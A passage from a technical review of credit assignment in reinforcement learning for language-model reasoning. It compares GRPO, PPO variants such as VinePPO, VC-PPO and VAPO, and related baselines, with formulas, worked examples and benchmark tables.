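| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1, 47.1, 45.9 | 78.6, 77.0, 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1, 61.0, 59.6 | 83.0, 81.5, 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7, 52.9, 49.9 | 77.4, 78.0, 78.9 |

GRPO had the best Pass@1 with every model, while evolution strategies had the best Pass@32. On the harder problems, evolution strategies achieved about 42 per cent of GRPO's improvement in Pass@1. With Qwen2.5-7B, their average was slightly lower than the base model's.

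The two follow-ups differ on whether evolution strategies harm performance on other tasks. Abdi and colleagues found that, as training on Countdown continued, evolution strategies reduced performance on an older common-sense task by about 10 per cent, while GRPO did not. Ba and colleagues found that performance on other tasks generally held up. They attribute the earlier result to overfitting on a training set of only 200 examples.

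Evolution strategies work on pretrained models, which suggests that pretraining makes many useful changes easy to find. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites evidence that the fine-tuning loss curves strongly in only a few directions, which may explain why so few copies suffice. Ba and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer copies. Reducing the number from 64 to 16 lowered the training reward by 0.035 with a 0.5B model, but by only 0.003 with a 3B model. However, the 3B model's reward was already about 0.90 out of 1, so extra copies had less room to improve it.

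Evolution strategies are weaker evidence that REINFORCE can tolerate noise from long responses. In the experiments by Qiu and colleagues, each copy of the model always writes its most probable token, so token sampling adds no noise. The noise comes from random changes to the weights and need not increase with the number of tokens. The experiments show that a model can learn usefully without token-level credit, but they don't test what happens when thousands of sampled tokens share one reward.

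### How noise builds up in long responses

Li and colleagues argue that the noise from long responses causes training to collapse. In their experiments, models often improved for a while before the gradient suddenly became much larger and performance fell sharply. Collapse was worse when models solved problems over several turns by running Python code. In that setting, every competing method collapsed within about 100 steps except SimpleTIR, which removes invalid episodes and collapsed later.

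To reduce this noise, they use the position-by-position baseline described earlier, the Optimal Token Baseline. With a group of $N$ responses and one final reward $R_i$ for each, the baseline at position $t$ is

$$B_t = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} W_{i,t}\,R_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} W_{i,t}}, \qquad W_{i,t} = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \Big(1 - 2\pi(y_{i,j}) + \sum_v \pi(v)^2\Big)$$

The term in brackets is the squared gradient at the model's output for one token, and $W_{i,t}$ is its running total in response $i$. The advantage of token $t$ is $R_i - B_t$. The baseline $B_t$ minimises the average of $W_{i,t}(R_i - B_t)^2$, which Li and colleagues use to approximate the noise. Responses with larger $W_{i,t}$ influence the baseline more because they could otherwise add the most noise.

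Suppose a group contains one correct response and one wrong one, whose running totals at position 100 are 10 and 30. The baseline there is $10/40 = 0.25$, so the two tokens at that position get advantages of +0.75 and −0.25. If the totals are 60 and 40 by position 1,000, the baseline is 0.60 and the advantages are +0.40 and −0.60.

The advantages change along the response, but if two responses had the same totals, a decisive step at position 100 in one would get the same advantage as a comma at position 100 in the other. This baseline is the same for every response in the group, whereas a true value estimate would depend on what each response says up to that point.

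The formula relies on several approximations. In particular, Li and colleagues assume that the gradients of different tokens in a response tend to point in similar directions, because calculating all their interactions would take too much computation. A version that ignored these interactions and used only the current token's squared gradient did worse.

The baseline also includes each response's own reward. This reduces the advantage of responses with large accumulated gradients, such as the wrong response at position 100, which would have an advantage of −1 if compared only with the other response. Li and colleagues consider the resulting bias negligible, but it could matter in a group of four. Some of the improvement may therefore come from giving noisy responses less weight, as well as from a better baseline.

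The method avoided collapse both in single-turn reasoning and when models could run code. Using groups of four saved 66 per cent of the tokens in the first setting and 68 per cent in the second. With groups of 16, the method's best AIME 2024 score for Qwen3-8B was 37.3 per cent, compared with 31.4 for GRPO. For Qwen2.5-7B with code, it was 41.5 per cent, compared with 27.6 for GRPO and 37.9 for SimpleTIR.

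### Short and long responses

We can combine the measured entropies with the ten-choice example to see how length affects noise. Suppose a fifth of the tokens are two-way choices with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the other tokens add no noise, and one further choice, with two equally likely options, decides the reward. A response of 100 tokens then has about 20 choices that don't affect the reward, and one of 10,000 tokens has about 2,000. With 256 responses per update, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about 0.96 for the short responses and 0.34 for the long ones. To match the accuracy of the short responses, we would need 100 times as many long ones, or 25,600 per update. Real responses may contain several decisive choices, and their gradients are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the effect of length.

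There is a good case for uniform credit when the pretrained model is strong and the responses are short. The remaining noise is small enough for an ordinary batch to average out. This fits Ahmadian and colleagues' finding that PPO did best in preference training when it relied least on its critic's predictions. The case also depends on the task, because even short responses are hard to learn from if the model almost never succeeds.

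GRPO and DAPO show that a strong pretrained model can still learn when responses are long, but starting from a strong model doesn't keep the noise small. Developers therefore need larger batches, a better baseline or more accurate credit. The Optimal Token Baseline already removes much of the instability with little extra compute, so more accurate credit would have to improve on it, not just on ordinary GRPO.

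## How uniform credit still separates useful tokens from useless ones

GRPO gives a decisive step and a comma in the same response the same advantage, but it can still teach the model to favor the step because it trains on several responses to each prompt. The step appears mainly in correct responses, so its rewards add up. If the comma appears equally often in correct and incorrect responses, its rewards and penalties cancel.

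### What cancels and what remains

Let $d_i$ be the gradient that makes response $i$ more likely. With uniform credit, the update for one prompt is $\sum_i \hat A_i d_i$. Now take any direction in parameter space, such as the one that makes a certain phrase more likely, and let $m_i$ measure how far $d_i$ points that way. In GRPO and RLOO the advantages within a group sum to zero, so subtracting the average $\bar m$ from every $m_i$ changes nothing:

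$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} \hat A_i\, m_i = \sum_{i=1}^{G} \hat A_i\,(m_i - \bar m)$$

The right-hand side is $G$ times the covariance between the advantage and $m_i$, so a direction equally present in all the responses gets no push. For pass-or-fail rewards, *MulFeRL* (2026) equivalently states that GRPO's update is proportional to the average gradient of the correct responses minus the average gradient of the wrong ones.

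Suppose a model computes 47 × 6 four times and gets it right twice. GRPO assigns an advantage of +1 to each correct attempt and −1 to each incorrect one. As in the ten-choice example, we give each choice its own log-odds parameter, with a gradient of $1-p$ if the model makes the choice and $-p$ if it doesn't.

| Choice | Correct responses with it | Wrong responses with it | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
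| Opening with "Split 47 into 40 and 7" | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| Writing "240 + 42" | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | +2 |
| Starting the last line with "So" | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 |
| Ending with an exclamation mark | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | +2 |

For "240 + 42", each correct response contributes $1-p$. Each wrong response made a different choice, which gives $-p$, and was penalised for it, which multiplies that by $-1$, so it contributes $p$. The total is 2 for any value of $p$.

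The exclamation mark gets the same push by coincidence. If it has no effect on the answer, other groups will push it the other way and its average push will be zero. The opening gets no push even though splitting 47 is a good step, with a true advantage of +0.50. All four responses used that opening, so the group contains no evidence of what happens without it.

This cancellation is the baseline's effect on individual tokens. The noise ratios in the ten-choice example already include it, so it doesn't reduce the noise of uniform credit any further.

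Mishra and colleagues measured how much the responses in a group overlap. While training Nemotron-4B on grade-school mathematics, they regularly stacked the gradient contributions of a prompt's responses into a matrix and computed its effective rank, $(\sum_i \sigma_i)^2 / \sum_i \sigma_i^2$, where the $\sigma_i$ are the matrix's singular values. The effective rank is roughly the number of directions across which the gradients are spread. It stayed near 2 for groups of two, four and eight responses. They conclude that each GRPO update moves the parameters along only about two directions, and that this limits what the model can learn about individual steps.

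That conclusion doesn't follow. The update for a prompt is the sum of the matrix's rows, which is a single direction under any method of credit assignment, including exact token credit. With only two responses, the matrix also can't have a rank above 2. The result for groups of eight is more informative, because it suggests that the responses' gradients have a lot in common, as cancellation requires. Even so, larger groups learned faster in the same experiments.

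### Tokens that move against their own advantage

If responses interact in this way, a response's advantage should poorly predict whether its individual tokens become more or less likely. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* by comparing each token's log-probability before and after a single GRPO update. Nearly half of the tokens moved in the opposite direction to their response's advantage. Correct and wrong responses had almost the same proportions of tokens that became more likely and less likely, and the changes were similar in size.

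Cheng and colleagues call this token flipping. It largely disappeared when they updated the model on correct responses only. They counted any change larger than one millionth, so many flips may be tiny. Random interference between tokens would also cause flips, so flipping alone isn't evidence that the interference helps.

To find its source, they approximated the change in the log-probability of token $j$ as

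$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\Big(\hat A_j\, \lVert g_j\rVert^2 + \sum_{k \neq j} \hat A_k\, \langle g_j, g_k\rangle\Big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch and $g_j$ is the gradient for token $j$. The first term comes from the token's own advantage. The second adds the effect of every other token in the batch, which is large if the two gradients point in similar directions.

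At the model's output layer, $\langle g_j, g_k\rangle$ is the similarity of the model's internal states at the two positions, multiplied by a factor that depends on the token probabilities. For two occurrences of the same token, this factor is $(1-p_j)(1-p_k)$, which is 0.25 if the model gave both a probability of 0.5 and 0.0001 if it gave both 0.99. For different tokens, the factor is usually close to zero. So the main interactions are between identical tokens that the model was unsure about.

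A masking test supports this account. Cheng and colleagues removed selected tokens from the update and measured how the probability of another token changed. Identical, low-confidence tokens had raised that probability in 75.0 per cent of cases, compared with 50.2 per cent for randomly chosen tokens. For tokens that met only one of the two conditions, the figures were 66.4 and 43.0 per cent. The test used plain gradient descent instead of the Adam optimiser, whose first step hardly depends on the size of the gradient. It therefore confirms which tokens interact, but the effect may be stronger or weaker under Adam.

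### Whether the surviving tokens are useful

Cheng and colleagues next compared two updates of the same model on the same batch, one using all the responses and one using only the correct ones. Training on only the correct responses mostly reinforced formatting and template tokens. Including the wrong responses shifted much of the reinforcement to nouns, verbs and the conjunctions that connect reasoning steps.

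Training only on correct responses differs from GRPO mainly in noise. It is REINFORCE with a baseline of zero, apart from how much each prompt counts, so for a given prompt its average update points in nearly the same direction as GRPO's. But in any one batch it reinforces whatever the correct responses happen to contain. If the model in the multiplication example uses the opening phrase 80 per cent of the time, two correct responses with that phrase give it a push of +0.40. Under GRPO, the two wrong responses also contain the phrase and cancel this push exactly.

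Cheng and colleagues tested more directly whether the tokens that became more likely also raise the chance of success. For each sampled token, they generated 256 completions that began with the token and 256 that began just before it. They divided the difference in success rates by one minus the token's probability, because some of the second set would choose the same token anyway. The result was higher on average for tokens that GRPO had made more likely than for those it had made less likely, in both correct and wrong responses.

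The gap was only a few thousandths of a unit of reward. Even with 256 completions on each side, the standard error for one token can exceed four hundredths, so the result holds for averages over many tokens but can't be used to pick out individual ones. The gap was widest among the 40 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy, and it grew with the number of prompts per batch and responses per prompt. This is how a noisy but unbiased gradient should behave. The results show that uniform credit favours useful tokens in practice, but not that it does so as efficiently as more accurate credit would.

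### Keeping the comparison intact

Training software can accidentally separate responses whose updates need to cancel. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, each batch had eight responses to each of 128 prompts, and the software split the batch into four smaller ones by token count. If two correct responses to a prompt land in one small batch and two wrong ones in the next, the first update reinforces their shared opening and the second penalises it. The second update can't exactly undo the first, because the first has already changed the model.

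Cheng and colleagues tried two remedies. One keeps all the responses to a prompt in the same small batch. The other delays each update until right and wrong responses are both well represented. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Standard GRPO | Prompts kept together | Outcomes balanced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
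| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

The 7.2-point gain with Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes partly from stability, since standard GRPO collapsed in that run. Balancing also discards some responses, so it uses more generated text per update. Keeping prompts together adds no overhead and needs no extra data, so its gains of 1.1 to 4.5 points are better evidence for cancellation. In another experiment, putting correct and wrong responses in separate small batches substantially reduced performance.

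These gains required no token-level credit, so a fair test of a finer-grained method should compare it with a version of GRPO that keeps each prompt's responses together.

### Shared openings as hidden step rewards

When responses begin with exactly the same text, we can calculate the credit for that text precisely. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that GRPO is then equivalent to a method that uses a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a response.

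The proof relies on identical openings having identical gradients. If three responses share an opening, replacing their advantages on those tokens with the average of the three leaves the update unchanged. That average is the mean reward of the three responses minus the mean reward of the whole group, all divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO therefore credits the opening with an estimate of its value relative to the prompt's, based on the completions in the group. The proof assumes that all tokens in the batch have equal weight and that each batch produces one update.

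Sullivan and Koller measured how often responses share openings while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. They found some useful overlap in 99.8 per cent of 6,700 groups of six responses. But a group counts even if only two of its responses share just one more opening token than the whole group does, so we can infer little from this figure about how much of a long response benefits. The overlapping share grew during training as the model's responses became more alike. After two responses diverge, exact averaging no longer applies, and any cancellation depends on the looser similarity that Cheng and colleagues describe.

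The hidden rewards also depend on how well the model completes each opening. In one of Sullivan and Koller's examples, three of six responses share an opening and earn 1, 0 and 0, while the other three earn 0.5 each. The responses that share the opening average 0.33, below the group average of 0.42, so GRPO makes that opening less likely even though the best response starts with it. Sullivan and Koller consider this a flaw. The update is right for the current policy, which earns less on average after that opening, but it could stop the model from learning to finish the opening well.

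The proposed remedy, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of responses that share it up to that point. (This λ is unrelated to the one in PPO.) With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 48.4 to 55.8 per cent without a KL penalty and from 53.9 to 57.4 per cent with one. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, it rose from 8.4 to 10.0 per cent without the penalty and fell from 10.0 to 9.7 per cent with it. Standard GRPO without the penalty lowered the larger model's accuracy from its starting value of 51.8 per cent, so part of the gain in that comparison came from avoiding this drop.

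### What outcome training teaches about steps

The same contrast can favour correct reasoning over flawed reasoning, even if the checker grades only the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves this for large groups, assuming that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose 30 per cent of responses reason correctly, and that correct reasoning succeeds 90 per cent of the time and flawed reasoning 20 per cent. GRPO's average advantage is then +1.00 for correct reasoning and −0.43 for flawed reasoning. A flawed response that reaches the right answer still gets +1.20, the same as a correctly reasoned one, so the preference for correct reasoning emerges only over many responses.

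Models trained only on final answers also get better at judging steps. In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way and tested it on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The model's ProcessBench score rose along with its problem-solving accuracy. On two of the four sets of problems, the score rose sharply within the first 80 training steps, ahead of accuracy.

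Feng and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B scored 83.5 and 83.7, while the best process reward model they tested scored 78.3. Those models differ in size and training, so the improvement within a single run is better evidence. The skill also had limits. When models judged their own solutions to hard problems, fewer than 10 per cent of the solutions they accepted were correct.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge in the same way. The judge reads a solution, reasons about it, labels each step as right or wrong and then gives a verdict on the whole. It gets a reward only if the verdict is correct, and GRPO gives every token, including the step labels, the same advantage. After training on 3,200 solutions, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's ProcessBench score rose from 60.3 to 85.2, although its training included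 no feedback on which steps were wrong.

Fan and colleagues explain this with a lower bound on the information that the judge's reasoning contains about the steps:

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \geq H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

$Z$ is the judge's reasoning, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ the true outcome and $R$ what the judge represents internally before it starts reasoning. $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, and $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty that corresponds to the judge's error rate. If the two outcomes are initially equally likely, the judge errs 10 per cent of the time and the steps fully determine the outcome, the reasoning must contain at least $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits about the steps. Experiments found that the judge can locate errors, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this, because reasoning that reveals only whether all the steps are right would also satisfy the bound.

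The effect also depends on the setup. Qwen3-4B-Instruct gained 13.9 points when it reasoned before giving labels, but only 0.7 when it did not. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's step judgments peaked early and then got worse while its verdicts kept improving, probably because the model had found a shortcut to the verdict. On agent tasks, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7 to 49.1 per cent. Fan and colleagues attribute this to a looser link between steps and outcomes, since an agent can fail by leaving out an action even if none of the actions it takes is visibly wrong.

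### Where the comparison fails

A group whose responses are all right or all wrong contains no contrast. With eight responses per prompt, this happens less than 1 per cent of the time if the model succeeds on half its attempts, 66 per cent if it succeeds on one in 20, and 92 per cent if it succeeds on one in 100. A critic can still assign credit in such groups, because it can predict that one wrong response came closer to success than another. Cheng and colleagues found that the value gap between favoured and disfavoured tokens shrank, and sometimes reversed, when nearly all the responses in a group had the same outcome.

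Comparing responses within a group also fails to isolate a decisive step that occurs in only one of them. If one response in eight is correct, GRPO gives every token in that response an advantage of 2.65. Nothing in the group distinguishes the step that solved the problem from other text that appears only in that response. The step has to appear again, in another group or on a similar problem, before training can distinguish it from that text.

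Longer responses make coincidences more common. Suppose each response contains the same 2,000 irrelevant choices, each with two equally likely options, and half the responses are correct. In a group of four, about 250 of those choices will match the outcome perfectly by chance, as the exclamation mark did. In a group of eight, about 16 will, and in a group of 16, usually none will. Real responses diverge, so fewer of their choices can be compared.

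In any one batch, GRPO also rewards habits that merely accompany success. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B and found that 18.2 per cent of the steps in solutions with correct answers were wrong, while 49.9 per cent of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were correct. The credit for a habit that doesn't affect the reward should average out over many batches, but nothing pushes the model to drop the habit. *Step Potential Advantage Estimation* (2026) attributes needlessly long reasoning to outcome-only credit, including a case where a model reached the right answer, kept checking and changed it to a wrong one.

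More data doesn't remove a habit that actually helps earn reward. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) points out that a model can choose the right option through flawed reasoning, especially if the wrong options are easy to eliminate. Exact token credit would also reward such reasoning, because a step that makes a lucky guess more likely has a positive advantage.

In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to find inputs that produce a given output from a string function. On problems like those in training, the model was about 90 per cent accurate and worked backwards from the output in 85 per cent of its responses. On three harder sets, it worked backwards less than half the time and otherwise tried possible inputs one by one. Accuracy fell to 6 per cent on the hardest set.

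Adding training problems with only one solution nearly doubled the use of backward reasoning on the harder sets and greatly improved accuracy. Pang and Wang attribute this to a larger gap in success between working backwards and guessing on these problems. Exact token credit on the original problems would have had the same expected gradient as GRPO, apart from the weight of each prompt, so finer credit alone could not have provided this larger gap.

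## Long reasoning: what accurate step values add

PPO's ties and losses against REINFORCE in preference training are weak evidence against finer credit, because PPO's critic may have been poor. A fair test needs accurate values for partial responses, and it needs responses longer than a summary or a chat reply, since the noise from uniform credit grows with length. Mathematics meets both needs. Solutions divide naturally into steps, and a checker can grade as many extra completions as the experimenter generates.

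### Restarts in place of a critic

Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced PPO's critic with value estimates from sampled completions. Their method, VinePPO, splits each response into steps, mostly at line breaks and punctuation. From the start of each step, the current policy samples $K = 9$ new completions, and their average reward is the estimated value at that point. All tokens in a step share the same advantage, which is the change in estimated value from the start of the step to its end.

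In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find $g(4)$ given $f(x) = 2x - 3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5 - 4x$. The first step should be to solve $f(x) = 4$ for $x$. The model instead set out to calculate $f(4)$. VinePPO gave that step an advantage of −0.6 and the other four steps an advantage of zero, whereas GRPO would have penalised all five equally.

Nine completions give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of 0.17 when the true value is 0.5. In another example, two steps in adding fractions received −0.3 and +0.4, although neither was a mistake or an insight. A single estimate that was too low by chance, at the point between them, could have produced both numbers. Such errors average out over many responses because each estimate is unbiased, whereas a critic can repeat the same error on every similar response.

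Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two models, RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on two datasets. MATH contains competition problems for secondary-school students, and GSM8K contains easier word problems. They first fine-tuned each model on the dataset's worked solutions and capped responses at 1,024 tokens. For PPO, they searched over many settings, including $\lambda$ between 0.95 and 1, and found that $\lambda = 1$ worked best. They used the same settings for VinePPO.

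PPO and VinePPO differ in how they compute advantages as well as in how accurate their values are. At $\lambda = 1$, PPO's advantage includes the randomness of everything the model writes afterwards. VinePPO's advantage is the immediate change in value, which corresponds to $\lambda = 0$ and leaves out most of that randomness. The experiment therefore compares noisy advantages from a critic of doubtful accuracy with much less noisy advantages from unbiased value estimates. This comparison is reasonable because relying so heavily on value estimates is safe only if they are accurate.

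### High explained variance, poor ranking

PPO's critic was well trained by the usual measure. Its explained variance, the share of the variation in true values that its predictions account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9. Kazemnejad and colleagues also estimated the true value at each step from 256 completions and counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of that estimate. The critic's accuracy rose gradually to 65 per cent, while VinePPO's nine-sample estimates were correct 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

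They then sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the highest value to the best one. For most of training, the critic did little better than the 20 per cent expected by chance. VinePPO's estimates were usually highest for the best step.

These two results are compatible because most of the variation in value can be between problems rather than within them. Suppose half the problems have an average value of 0.8 and half have 0.2, and each partial response is worth 0.15 more or less than its problem's average. The variance between problems is 0.09 and the variance within them is 0.0225. A critic that always predicted the problem's average would have an explained variance of $0.09/0.1125 = 0.80$ but would be useless for choosing between steps. Its baseline would be much the same as RLOO's average, but it would require a second network.

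The critic's errors also grew towards the end of a response, while VinePPO's shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data closely enough for the critic to rely on memorised values, while later steps are more varied. A higher sampling temperature, which makes responses more diverse, caused PPO to diverge on the 7B model but sped up VinePPO.

### What the restarts gained and cost

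VinePPO had the highest test accuracy with both models on both datasets, ahead of PPO, GRPO and RLOO, and its lead over PPO was wider on the harder MATH problems. It also generalised better, with higher test accuracy at any given training accuracy. The table shows its efficiency on MATH.

| | RhoMath 1.1B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per training step, PPO | 80 | 312 |
| Seconds per training step, VinePPO | 380 | 583 |
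| Reduction in steps needed to match PPO's best accuracy | 9 times | 2.8 times |
| Reduction in time needed to match it | 3.0 times | 1.51 times |

For the 7B model, the figures are consistent. VinePPO's steps take 1.87 times as long, but it needs 2.8 times fewer of them, so it is about 1.5 times faster overall. For the 1.1B model, the average step times imply that it is about 1.9 times faster, not 3.0. VinePPO is faster with either figure, but the larger one depends on something other than the averages, perhaps quicker steps early in training.

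The time comparison includes only VinePPO and PPO. GRPO and RLOO train no critic and generate no extra completions, so their steps should take less time than those of either method in the table. The experiment doesn't show whether VinePPO would overtake them in the same number of hours.

Kazemnejad and colleagues matched all the methods on training episodes, at 64 per problem. That count leaves out most of the text that VinePPO generates. If a response has ten equal steps, VinePPO's nine completions from the start of each step add up to about 50 full responses. Software can generate these completions in large parallel batches, so the training step took only two to five times as long. A stricter comparison would give GRPO the same amount of time, with larger groups or more prompts. GRPO and RLOO also started from PPO's settings, with only the KL penalty tuned further.

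Even so, increasing the number of restarts, $K$, from 1 to 3 to 9 raised the 1.1B model's accuracy and shortened training overall, although each step took longer. Kazemnejad and colleagues argue that compute is best used to run more episodes when the policy is randomly initialised, but that with a capable model it is worth using more compute to make each update more accurate.

### Why PPO collapses on long responses

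Responses in current reasoning training are often ten times as long as the ones in these experiments, and standard PPO can fail at that length. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics with PPO's usual settings. Soon after training began, the model's responses became much shorter and its accuracy on AIME fell at the same time. Its accuracy ended at 5.6 per cent, while GRPO reached 35.8 per cent.

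They trace the collapse to two common practices in preference training. One is starting the critic from the reward model. A reward model learns to score finished responses, so it tends to give lower scores to less complete ones. The critic's predictions therefore rise as a response goes on, whatever the response contains. Each rise counts as a positive advantage, and the rises accumulate most for the earliest tokens. As a result, the language model learns to favour what appears early in a response and stops producing long chains of reasoning.

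The other habit is to set $\lambda$ to 0.95. PPO normally uses the same $\lambda$ to compute the critic's training targets, so the final reward's weight in these targets shrinks with distance from the end of the response, as it does in the advantages. The weight is $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$ at 100 tokens before the end and about $5 \times 10^{-23}$ at 1,000. Over most of a long response, the critic is therefore learning from its own predictions.

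Yuan and colleagues fix both faults in a method they call value-calibrated PPO, or VC-PPO. Before training the policy, they freeze it, generate responses with it and train the critic on the actual outcomes. During training, they keep $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets but use a lower $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages. This keeps the critic's targets unbiased, and regression can average out their noise over many examples.

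In tests with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, they varied only the policy's $\lambda$:

| Method | AIME accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.9 | 34.3 |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.95 | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.99 | 41.9 |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 1 | 29.4 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |

This table is some of the best evidence that a critic can supply useful credit in long reasoning. At $\lambda = 1$, the critic acts only as a baseline, and PPO did worse than GRPO. At 0.95, a token's advantage depends mostly on how the critic's prediction changes over the next 20 tokens or so, and PPO did better. If those changes had been meaningless, relying on them should have made PPO worse. Ahmadian and colleagues found the opposite in preference training, where PPO improved as $\lambda$ approached 1, but their critic lacked these repairs.

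With the limit raised to about 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8 per cent on AIME 2024 and GRPO scored 38.9. Most of the training problems were mathematical, and VC-PPO's advantage did not carry over to science or programming. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GRPO scored 49.4 and VC-PPO 48.8. Their scores on programming problems were also nearly the same.

### VAPO and its seven changes

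A month later, *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), also from ByteDance, extended this method and reported 60.4 per cent on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-32B. The best earlier results from the same base model were 50 per cent for DAPO and 47 per cent for DeepSeek's GRPO run. VAPO matched DAPO's score with 60 per cent as many update steps, and three separate runs all peaked between 60 and 61 per cent.

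VAPO makes seven changes to PPO, and the team removed them one at a time.

| Version | AIME 2024, per cent |
|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60 |
| Without generating 16 responses per prompt | 55 |
| Without extra imitation of correct responses | 54 |
| Without equal weight for all tokens in the batch | 53 |
| Without the raised upper clipping limit | 46 |
| Without adapting λ to response length | 45 |
| Without separate λ for critic and policy | 33 |
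| Without pretraining the critic | 11 |
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |

Three of VAPO's changes concern the critic or how PPO uses it. Removing any one of them lowered the score below the 50 that DAPO reached without a critic, so a badly trained or badly used critic was worse than none. But the ablations don't measure how much a good critic adds, because none of them removes it. Measuring that would require keeping VAPO's other changes and replacing the critic with the average reward of the 16 responses.

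Without that version, the ten-point lead over DAPO can't be attributed to the critic. VAPO shares DAPO's raised clipping limit and equal weighting of tokens, so those don't explain the gap. The extra imitation loss might, since DAPO has nothing like it and removing it from VAPO lowered the score by six points. DAPO also skips prompts on which all responses earn the same reward, which is not one of VAPO's changes. Yue and colleagues took the DAPO and GRPO scores from earlier reports instead of running the methods themselves. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a ten-point lead amounts to three problems, although averaging over 32 attempts at each problem reduces the noise from sampling.

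VAPO nonetheless relies on its critic more heavily than it may appear. For a response of $l$ tokens, it sets the policy's $\lambda$ to

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\, l}$$

This gives 0.98 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. The weights in the advantage formula then add up to $0.05\,l$, so an advantage mainly reflects changes in the critic's predictions over roughly the next twentieth of the response. At either length, the final reward has a weight of only about $e^{-20}$, or two parts in a billion, in the first token's advantage. Apart from the imitation loss, almost everything the policy learns about early tokens therefore comes through the critic. VAPO would have been very unlikely to score 60 if its critic had no information about partial responses.

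### PPO that hardly uses its critic

Other teams got good results from PPO by relying on the critic as little as possible. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained 7B and 32B Qwen2.5 models using plain PPO with $\lambda = 1$, no KL penalty, and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The 32B model outperformed DeepSeek's GRPO-trained model from the same base on AIME 2024, MATH500 and GPQA Diamond, with a tenth of the training steps.

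The reduction in steps is hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues used 128 prompts with 64 responses each, or 8,192 responses, in every step. They trained on 129,000 problems they had collected themselves and finished with 100 steps on about 13,000 problems that the model had rarely solved. The result shows that PPO can work without VC-PPO's repairs, but it doesn't separate the critic's contribution from that of the data.

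*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on DeepSeek's reasoning models, compares PPO and GRPO more directly, in runs on MATH with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite (16 billion parameters, 2.4 billion active per token). PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with $\lambda$ at 0.95, and came close to GRPO but didn't pass it with $\lambda$ at 1. DeepSeek chose GRPO because PPO needed this tuning and a second network about as large as the policy. Ordinary PPO has a single $\lambda$, so raising it to 1 also corrects the critic's targets, and the improvement is what Yuan and colleagues' diagnosis would predict.

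According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), PPO at $\lambda = 1$ clearly outperformed GRPO on logic puzzles in the Logic-RL project, though the project trained on only one dataset. *Le Critique* (2026) recommends $\lambda = 1$ as a general rule for language models, on the grounds that an imperfect critic then makes the gradient noisier without biasing it.

That rule conflicts with VC-PPO, where $\lambda = 1$ gave the worst result of the four settings. Batch size may explain part of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues made one policy update from each set of 8,192 responses, whereas VAPO made one for every 512. A larger batch averages out more of the noise that a lower $\lambda$ is meant to remove, and Wei and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied batch size directly. VC-PPO also pretrains its critic, which makes a lower $\lambda$ less risky. None of these studies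 varied $\lambda$, batch size and critic quality together, so this explanation remains a guess.

### One value for the whole response

If a critic helps mainly by accurately estimating how hard the problem is, it doesn't need the response as input. *SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a critic that predicts, from the prompt alone, the chance that the policy will solve the problem. Every token then receives the same advantage, $R - V_\phi(x)$. This is uniform credit with a learned baseline, and unlike GRPO it works with a single response per prompt.

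They trained two reasoning models that DeepSeek had distilled into smaller Qwen models, and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.96 | 52.49 |
| PPO, λ = 1 | 44.06 | 56.44 |
| RLOO | 46.15 | 57.02 |
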